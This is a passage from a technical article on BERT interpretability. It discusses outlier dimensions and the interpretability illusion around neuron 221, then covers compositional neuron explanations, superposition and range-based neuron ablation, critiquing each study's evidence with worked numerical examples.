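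Other methods carry a similar risk. Probeless ranks dimensions by the difference between two averages, so it favours dimensions with a wide range. If singular nouns are more frequent than plural ones in the data, a dimension that tracks frequency could rank high for grammatical number. Sparse coding minimises squared error, so it may use some of its factors to reconstruct the outliers. Standardising the vectors first, or comparing words of equal frequency, would help rule out these effects.

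### Why linguistic categories miss these dimensions

Tag sets describe words and their roles in a sentence. None of the tag sets that researchers matched with BERT's clusters has a label for "frequent in the training text" or "first token of the input". The label "first word" comes closest, but it marks the first real word, which follows the CLS token.

Looking at the texts that most activate an outlier dimension wouldn't help much either, because its value is large for nearly every token and the texts would share no obvious topic or grammar. Dalvi and colleagues' limits on common words before clustering make the pattern even harder to see, because they remove much of the difference between common and rare words. Researchers found these dimensions from their large values and their effect on the model, and only later asked what they track.

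### Newer models

Recent masked models also produce vectors that point in similar directions. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) compares four Turkish models. The average cosine similarity of random sentence pairs is 0.78 in BERTurk and between 0.92 and 0.98 in the other three. In all four, the direction with the most variance accounts for only 6% to 9% of the total variance. The high similarities therefore come mainly from an offset that all sentences share, which subtracting the mean would remove. The comparison doesn't show whether this offset lies in one hidden dimension or in many. It also uses vectors averaged over whole sentences, which resemble one another more than the vectors of single tokens do.

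Masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in hidden tokens over many steps, also have attention sinks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) shows this for LLaDA-8B. *Sink-Aware Pruning* reports that these sinks can move or disappear from one step to the next, and that blocking attention to them does little harm. A fixed position can't explain sinks that move. However, these results are about attention and don't show whether the same models have outlier dimensions.

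The size of the outliers varies greatly among recent large language models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest dimension holds between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on the model. BERT's figures are therefore a poor guide to a newer model such as ModernBERT, and researchers who want to compare ModernBERT's vectors would first have to measure each dimension's contribution.

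## Neurons that look simple but respond to several concepts

BERT depends heavily on its outlier dimensions, although the texts that activate them most have no obvious theme. For other hidden dimensions, the top texts can share a clear theme that the dimension doesn't track. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found many such dimensions, which they call neurons, in BERT's last layer.

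### Neuron 221

Their main example is neuron 221 in layer 12 of uncased BERT-base. When they ran questions from Quora through the model, the questions that activated this neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Based on these questions alone, a researcher would probably label the neuron "song meanings".

In Wikipedia passages, the same neuron's top sentences describe dated events, such as Everton discussing a new stadium in June 2006 or an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a sample of novels, its top sentences describe characters taking out an object, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. The model was the same each time, and each list would look convincing on its own.

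### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues used four corpora:

| Corpus | Content | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | Questions from Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wikipedia | A random sample of the encyclopedia | 203,736 |
| BookCorpus | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

They represented each sentence by its CLS vector from the last layer, without fine-tuning the model. For comparison, they measured activations along random directions.

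Annotators saw ten sentences from one corpus and judged whether at least three of them shared a pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The ten were either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random selection. The annotators knew the corpus but not which of the three they were looking at. Two people judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
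|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Dalvi and colleagues' annotation of clusters lacked a control like the random sentences. This control shows that people's tendency to see patterns can't explain most of the result. But at least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, so one reader's judgement is weak evidence.

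Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. This fits the argument that nothing in BERT's attention and feed-forward blocks makes individual hidden dimensions different from other directions. A recognisable theme among a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron is special, because the top sentences for almost any direction would share one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging patterns with the same meaning. It isn't clear how many neurons this average covers. Their results table lists 25 neuron sets (5 from Quora, 8 from QNLI, 6 from Wikipedia and 6 from the novels). Showing annotators 25 neurons in all four corpora would have taken 100 sets, so either "25 neurons" counts combinations of a neuron and a corpus, or the average includes annotations that the table leaves out. One set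 can also contain more than one pattern, so a count above 1 doesn't always mean that the pattern changed between corpora.

### Three causes of the illusion

The first cause is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English, and BERT places these parts in different regions of its vector space. A linear classifier could predict a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. The top sentences from two corpora can therefore have similar values in one dimension but differ in most of the others.

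However, when Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten sentences from two corpora, the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus had a higher activation than any from the other. Suppose a neuron's top Wikipedia sentences had activations from 0.7 to 0.9 and its top Quora questions from 0.4 to 0.6. A top-ten list drawn from both corpora would then contain only Wikipedia sentences. One could argue that the neuron responds to the Wikipedia pattern and that the Quora questions are merely the closest matches in that corpus.

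The second cause, which explains why patterns appear at all, is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this local semantic coherence. If a question about a song has the highest value in dimension 221, other questions about songs will probably have high values there too, because their vectors are similar in most dimensions. The ten sentences with the highest values would then share a theme even if the dimension didn't represent any particular concept.

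The third cause is annotator error. Some annotators found about 0.5 patterns per direction, while another found 1.6.

### Testing for local coherence

To test the second cause, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a neuron's top sentences are as close to one another as they are to their nearest neighbours in the full space. They measured closeness with dot products. For each top sentence, they made one histogram of its dot products with its ten nearest neighbours and another of the dot products among the top sentences. The locality score is the overlap of the two histograms:

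*L* = Σ min(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*)) / Σ max(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*))

where *h*₁(*i*) and *h*₂(*i*) are the numbers of values in bin *i*.

For example, suppose the bins are low, medium and high similarity, and the nearest neighbours have counts of 0, 4 and 6. If the top sentences have counts of 2, 5 and 3, the smaller counts from each bin add up to 7 and the larger ones to 13, so the score is 7/13 ≈ 0.54. If the top sentences have little in common, with counts of 8, 2 and 0, the score is 2/18 ≈ 0.11.

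The average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one. It was higher for directions with a pattern in all four corpora, but the difference was statistically significant only for Quora and the novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from local coherence.

The scores suggest only that top sentences with a shared pattern tend to lie closer together. Both averages are near zero on a scale that runs to 1. Narrow bins may explain the low averages, but if so, the scores can't be used to measure how much of a pattern is due to local coherence. The comparison group was also small, since both annotators had rejected only 3 of the 58 neuron and direction sets and disagreed on another 8. As Bolukbasi and colleagues note, a high score also can't be used to tell whether the sentences are close because of a local cluster or because they share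 a concept that the direction tracks.

A few unusual sentences might also produce the patterns. The 1% of Quora questions that lie farthest from the others fill 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists for that corpus. One of them, about the meaning of a line in a Snoop Dogg song, is in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Neuron 221's apparent response to songs may therefore be partly due to Quora's outliers. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

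### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways BERT's vector space may represent a concept, such as mathematics. One can picture the space as a map on which every sentence is a point. Quora questions lie on a western island, Wikipedia sentences lie on an eastern one, and a neuron's activation increases towards the north.

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. On both islands, sentences about mathematics become more common towards the north.
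- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works in only one region. Mathematics becomes more common towards the north of the western island, but not on the eastern island.
- A *local* concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics lie together in one village, and going north from other parts of the island doesn't steadily lead to more of them.

Each corpus occupies its own region of the model's activation space, where sentences on the same topic cluster together. If a cluster about mathematics lies where a neuron's values are highest in that region, the corpus's top ten sentences for the neuron will all be about mathematics, even though the neuron's link to mathematics is only local. On this view, neuron 221 reaches its highest values on questions about songs in Quora, dated events in Wikipedia and objects being taken out in the novels.

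The clusters that Dalvi and colleagues named could all be local concepts, because clustering groups words that lie close together, whether or not any direction corresponds to the concept. A probe finds a direction, but if it was trained on a single corpus, researchers can't tell from it whether that direction is global or dataset-level.

### Words that become steadily more common

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global concepts by using words as a stand-in for them. For each neuron, they divided the sentences in a corpus into five groups, from lowest activation to highest, and counted how often a word appeared in each group. If the counts always rise or always fall from one group to the next, they call the neuron-word pair monotonic. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer as neuron 275's activation increases.

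Five different counts can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Only two of these are monotonic, one rising and one falling, so the chance level is 2/120, or about 1.7%. The following table shows results for the 915 words and punctuation marks that occur at least 100 times in each corpus:

| Corpora | Monotonic in each | Monotonic in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | 27.0% | |
| QNLI | 22.7% | |
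| Wikipedia | 29.6% | |
| Quora | 27.8% | |
| QNLI and Wikipedia | 10.9% | 10.7% |
| Novels and Quora | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| Novels and QNLI | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.6% |

In single corpora, the share of word-neuron pairs that are monotonic is about 14 to 18 times the chance level. But most of these pairs aren't monotonic in all four corpora. Some even reverse direction, so that as a neuron's activation increases, a word becomes more common in the novels and rarer in the Wikipedia passages. Reversals are much less frequent between QNLI and Wikipedia, which both contain encyclopedia text. These differences are good evidence for dataset-level directions.

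The 1.9% of pairs that are monotonic in all four corpora is far above chance. If the orders were random, a pair would be monotonic in all four with a probability of (1/60)⁴, about one in 13 million. One would therefore expect none among the 768 × 915 = 702,720 pairs, but 1.9% is more than 13,000 pairs.

Random orders are too easy a standard, however, because monotonic pairs are common within each corpus. A stricter standard is the rate expected if whether a pair is monotonic in one corpus were independent of whether it is in the others. Multiplying the rates observed in the four corpora gives 0.5% for pairs that are monotonic in all four and about 0.06% for those that also go in the same direction. The observed 1.6% is roughly 25 times the second figure, so some directions track the same words in very different texts.

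The quotation mark is monotonic along the most neurons (125), followed by "can" (120), "is" (99) and "are" (98). Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent pervasive concepts, such as pronouns and common verbs, as global directions. Sentence length could be a simpler explanation. Longer sentences contain more of most common words, so a neuron that tracked length would be monotonic for dozens of them. Dividing each count by the total number of words in its group would rule this out. The test also favors frequent words because their counts fluctuate less, so it may miss global directions for rarer words.

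Lists of top sentences are a poor way to find global directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a direction that combines ten global concepts. Each of its ten top sentences might be about a different concept, so annotators would see no pattern. Failing to find a pattern is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningless.

### Three kinds of composite concept

To say what it means for a neuron to encode several concepts, one first has to define a simple concept. Suppose that a unit counts as active when its value is above some threshold. It encodes a simple concept if a single property picks out nearly the same texts as the unit does, whatever corpus the texts come from. It encodes a composite concept if no single property does this but a combination does. There are three kinds:

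| Kind | Texts that activate the unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several facets together | Those that have all the properties at once | First names of German footballers |
| Logical combination | Those that satisfy a formula with "and", "or" and "not" whose parts are related | Sports fields of any kind except football fields |
| Unrelated mixture | Those that have any one of several unconnected properties | Song meanings, dated events |

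The first kind corresponds to the multi-faceted clusters of word vectors. Researchers can test for it by removing one property at a time, for instance by replacing the German names with Brazilian ones. If the unit depends on all the properties together, its activation should fall each time. If it responds to an unrelated mixture, each property should activate it alone.

Logical form alone does not distinguish these kinds. Facets combine concepts with "and", and unrelated mixtures combine them with "or", so both are logical combinations. "Tennis court or baseball field" has the same form as "song meaning or dated event", but it counts as a single abstraction only because people can name what its parts have in common. A neuron is polysemantic if it encodes an unrelated mixture, so calling it polysemantic always involves judging which concepts are related.

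### Searching for logical combinations

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the search for such formulas. They first convert a neuron's activations into on and off by means of a threshold, then score a formula by its overlap with the active inputs:

overlap = (inputs where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (inputs where at least one of the two holds)

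Suppose a neuron is active on 20 of 100 sentences. Fifteen of the 100 are about football, and the neuron is active on 10 of them, so the overlap for "football" is 10 / (20 + 15 − 10) = 0.40. Twelve others are about tennis, and the neuron is active on 8 of them. The overlap for "football or tennis" is therefore higher, at 18 / (20 + 27 − 18) ≈ 0.62. If those 27 sentences include exactly five headlines, and none of the five activates the neuron, the overlap for "(football or tennis) and not headline" is 18 / (20 + 22 − 18) = 0.75.

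There are too many formulas to test, so Mu and Andreas keep the ten best at each length and extend only those. They tested the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and on a BiLSTM, an older type of text model, which they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

In the image model, one neuron's best single label was "bullring", but longer formulas showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised their average overlap with the neurons' activations from 0.059 to 0.099. In a random sample of 128 neurons, Mu and Andreas judged 69% to have learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to be polysemantic. Even the best formulas overlap little with the activations, so a neuron that seems coherent may also respond to much that its formula leaves out.

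The text model's neurons often follow simple rules about which words appear. One neuron tends to activate when "man" occurs in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushes the model towards the answer "contradiction". The better a short formula described a neuron, the less accurate the model was on the inputs that activated it (a correlation of −0.60). Mu and Andreas attribute this to shortcuts, since a rule about single words is too simple for the task.

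A high overlap doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Mu and Andreas label one of their four main text neurons "unclear", although it has the highest overlap of the four, 0.586. Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in the second, which is true of most sentence pairs. A neuron that is active most of the time will overlap with any formula that is true most of the time. Longer formulas may also improve the score partly by fitting accidents of the dataset, since allowing them can't lower the best possible score. Given the illusion, a natural check is to find the formula in one corpus and measure its overlap in another.

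The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Mu and Andreas did not validate that their explanations reflect what the model does. They did use the formulas to write inputs that changed the model's predictions in the expected way, but changing a word affects many neurons at once. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) still uses the overlap score and calculates separately how much of it comes from elements with one concept and how much from elements with several.

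Nobody seems to have published a comparable search on BERT. The method would suit BERT's feed-forward neurons better than its hidden dimensions, which would need separate formulas for large positive and large negative values.

### Unrelated mixtures and superposition

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated concepts is superposition. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes it as the result of a model encoding more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles to one another, so activating one also slightly activates others, an effect called interference.

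Take vectors with two numbers and three features: songs along (0.87, 0.5), dates along (−0.87, 0.5) and recipes along (0, −1). The three directions are 120 degrees apart. A text's vector is the sum of the directions for the features it contains, and its activation along each direction is the dot product:

| Text contains | Vector | Songs | Dates | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A song | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
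| A date | (−0.87, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A recipe | (0, −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A song and a date | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a text contains only one feature, the three directions identify it correctly. If it contains two, interference halves their activations, and if it contains all three, the activations cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works well only if few features occur at once. Sparse coding, which is meant to recover directions like these, relies on the same condition.

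The second hidden dimension in the example is polysemantic, because its value is 0.5 for both songs and dates. In a corpus of questions that mention songs but no dates, its top sentences would all be about songs. In an encyclopedia with many dates and few songs, they would all be about dates. Two global features would then produce the same illusion as neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that a global concept can't be the source of a pattern that changes between corpora. This holds for a single concept, but a neuron that mixes several global concepts can produce such a pattern.

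The two explanations make different predictions for sentences that contain both a song and a date. If neuron 221 mixes two global features, these sentences should activate it more than similar sentences with only a song or only a date. One of its top Wikipedia sentences contains both music and a date, with Queen's manager announcing a new record contract on 20 August 2010. One example is weak evidence, but researchers could easily test the prediction by adding dates to questions about songs and song titles to sentences about dated events.

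A hidden dimension can also mix features without superposition. Two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) are at right angles and don't interfere, yet the second dimension responds equally to both. This mixing happens whenever features don't line up with the dimensions, and there is little reason to expect them to line up in BERT's layer outputs. Polysemantic dimensions are therefore weak evidence that BERT represents more than 768 features in a layer.

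According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), single-concept and polysemantic neurons can occur in the same layer of a model with superposition, perhaps because the most important or frequent features get their own neurons.

### Other layers, other vectors and newer tests

The annotation covered only a few neurons, all in the last layer, and used only CLS vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too. The use of CLS vectors is a more serious limitation. Without fine-tuning, the CLS vector isn't a meaningful summary of a sentence, so its dimensions may be harder to interpret than those of ordinary word vectors. A word's vector also reflects the word itself, which could make the top texts for each dimension more consistent across corpora.

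Baeumel and colleagues say the study shows that none of the patterns found in the separate corpora reflects what a neuron encodes. This overstates the evidence, because some neurons track the same words in all four corpora, and a pattern found in one corpus might be one of several things a neuron encodes.

No one seems to have directly replicated these findings on newer masked models such as ModernBERT. The closest recent test that includes BERT is *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned BERT to classify news articles, emotions and encyclopedia entries, and studied the hidden dimensions of the second-to-last layer. They propose that a polysemantic dimension may separate its concepts by using a different range of values for each.

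For each category, the researchers calculate the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of a dimension's values and assign the category the range from *μ* − 2.5*σ* to *μ* + 2.5*σ*. If sports articles average 0.2 and business articles 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, their ranges are −0.05 to 0.45 and 0.55 to 1.05. To remove "sports", they set the dimension to zero only when its value falls in the sports range.

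Haider and colleagues compared this with setting whole dimensions to zero, using half of BERT's dimensions in both cases. The table gives the change in percentage points, first for whole dimensions and then for ranges:

| Dataset | Accuracy, removed category | Accuracy, other categories | Confidence, other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (4 categories) | −27.1 / −26.1 | +1.2 / +1.3 | −7.4 / −0.9 |
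| Emotions | −29.1 / −27.9 | +1.3 / +1.4 | −26.5 / −6.9 |
| Encyclopedia entries (14 categories) | −2.8 / −1.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | −1.7 / 0.0 |

Zeroing only a range of each dimension's values preserves BERT's confidence in the other categories, which supports the idea that the same dimensions help represent several categories. But even zeroing whole dimensions didn't reduce BERT's accuracy on the other categories. The range method's large advantage in accuracy appears in GPT-2 and Llama, which predict the next word.

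In the fine-tuned BERT, the values for two categories overlapped by less than 25% in 52% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The categories were separated much better than in GPT-2, but fine-tuning had trained the model to separate exactly these categories. Each test also used categories from a single dataset, so we can't tell from it whether a range that means "sports" in news articles means the same in novels.

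Their criterion for polysemantic neurons is also loose. A neuron counts as polysemantic if it is among the 30% with the largest average activations, ignoring the sign, for more than one category. An outlier dimension, which has large activations for nearly every text, would qualify even if it carried no information about any category. A dimension that measured one graded property, such as how much an article is about money, could also qualify.

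Other recent methods look for several concepts from the start. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) divides the inputs that represent a neuron's concept into two groups and measures how much the groups differ in meaning, though its tests are on image models. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to sort the texts that activate a neuron into separate meanings and revise each explanation according to how well it matches the activations. For neurons in large language models, these explanations match the activations better than single explanations written in one step. Either approach could still miss neuron 221's other patterns if researchers used it on BERT with Quora questions alone.

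### Neurons tied to an output word

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that the illusion may not apply to some neurons. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of next-word models, they study feed-forward neurons whose output weights closely match the embedding of one word. Such a neuron makes that word more likely whenever it is active, so they expect the neuron to behave consistently whatever the text is about.

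Neo and colleagues also took their texts from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. In the 50 cases they report, the 20 texts that most strongly activated a neuron always came from at least two parts of the Pile, and usually from four or more. This is encouraging, but they didn't compare the top texts from each part separately, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did to expose the illusion. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

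A neuron can have a consistent effect on the output while responding to several concepts in the input. For example, one neuron promotes the word "number". One attention head helps activate it in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another in phrases about identification, such as "passport number". Researchers might call this neuron polysemantic if they read the texts that activate it most, but would call it simple if they looked at its output.

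BERT also has feed-forward neurons with a fairly consistent effect, such as the one Niu and colleagues found for plural determiners. Researchers could test Neo and colleagues' argument on a masked model by collecting the texts that activate this neuron most in each of three corpora (questions, encyclopedia articles and novels), then suppressing the neuron in each. If the argument is right, the topics of those texts may differ between corpora, but suppression should make "these" and "those" less likely in all three.
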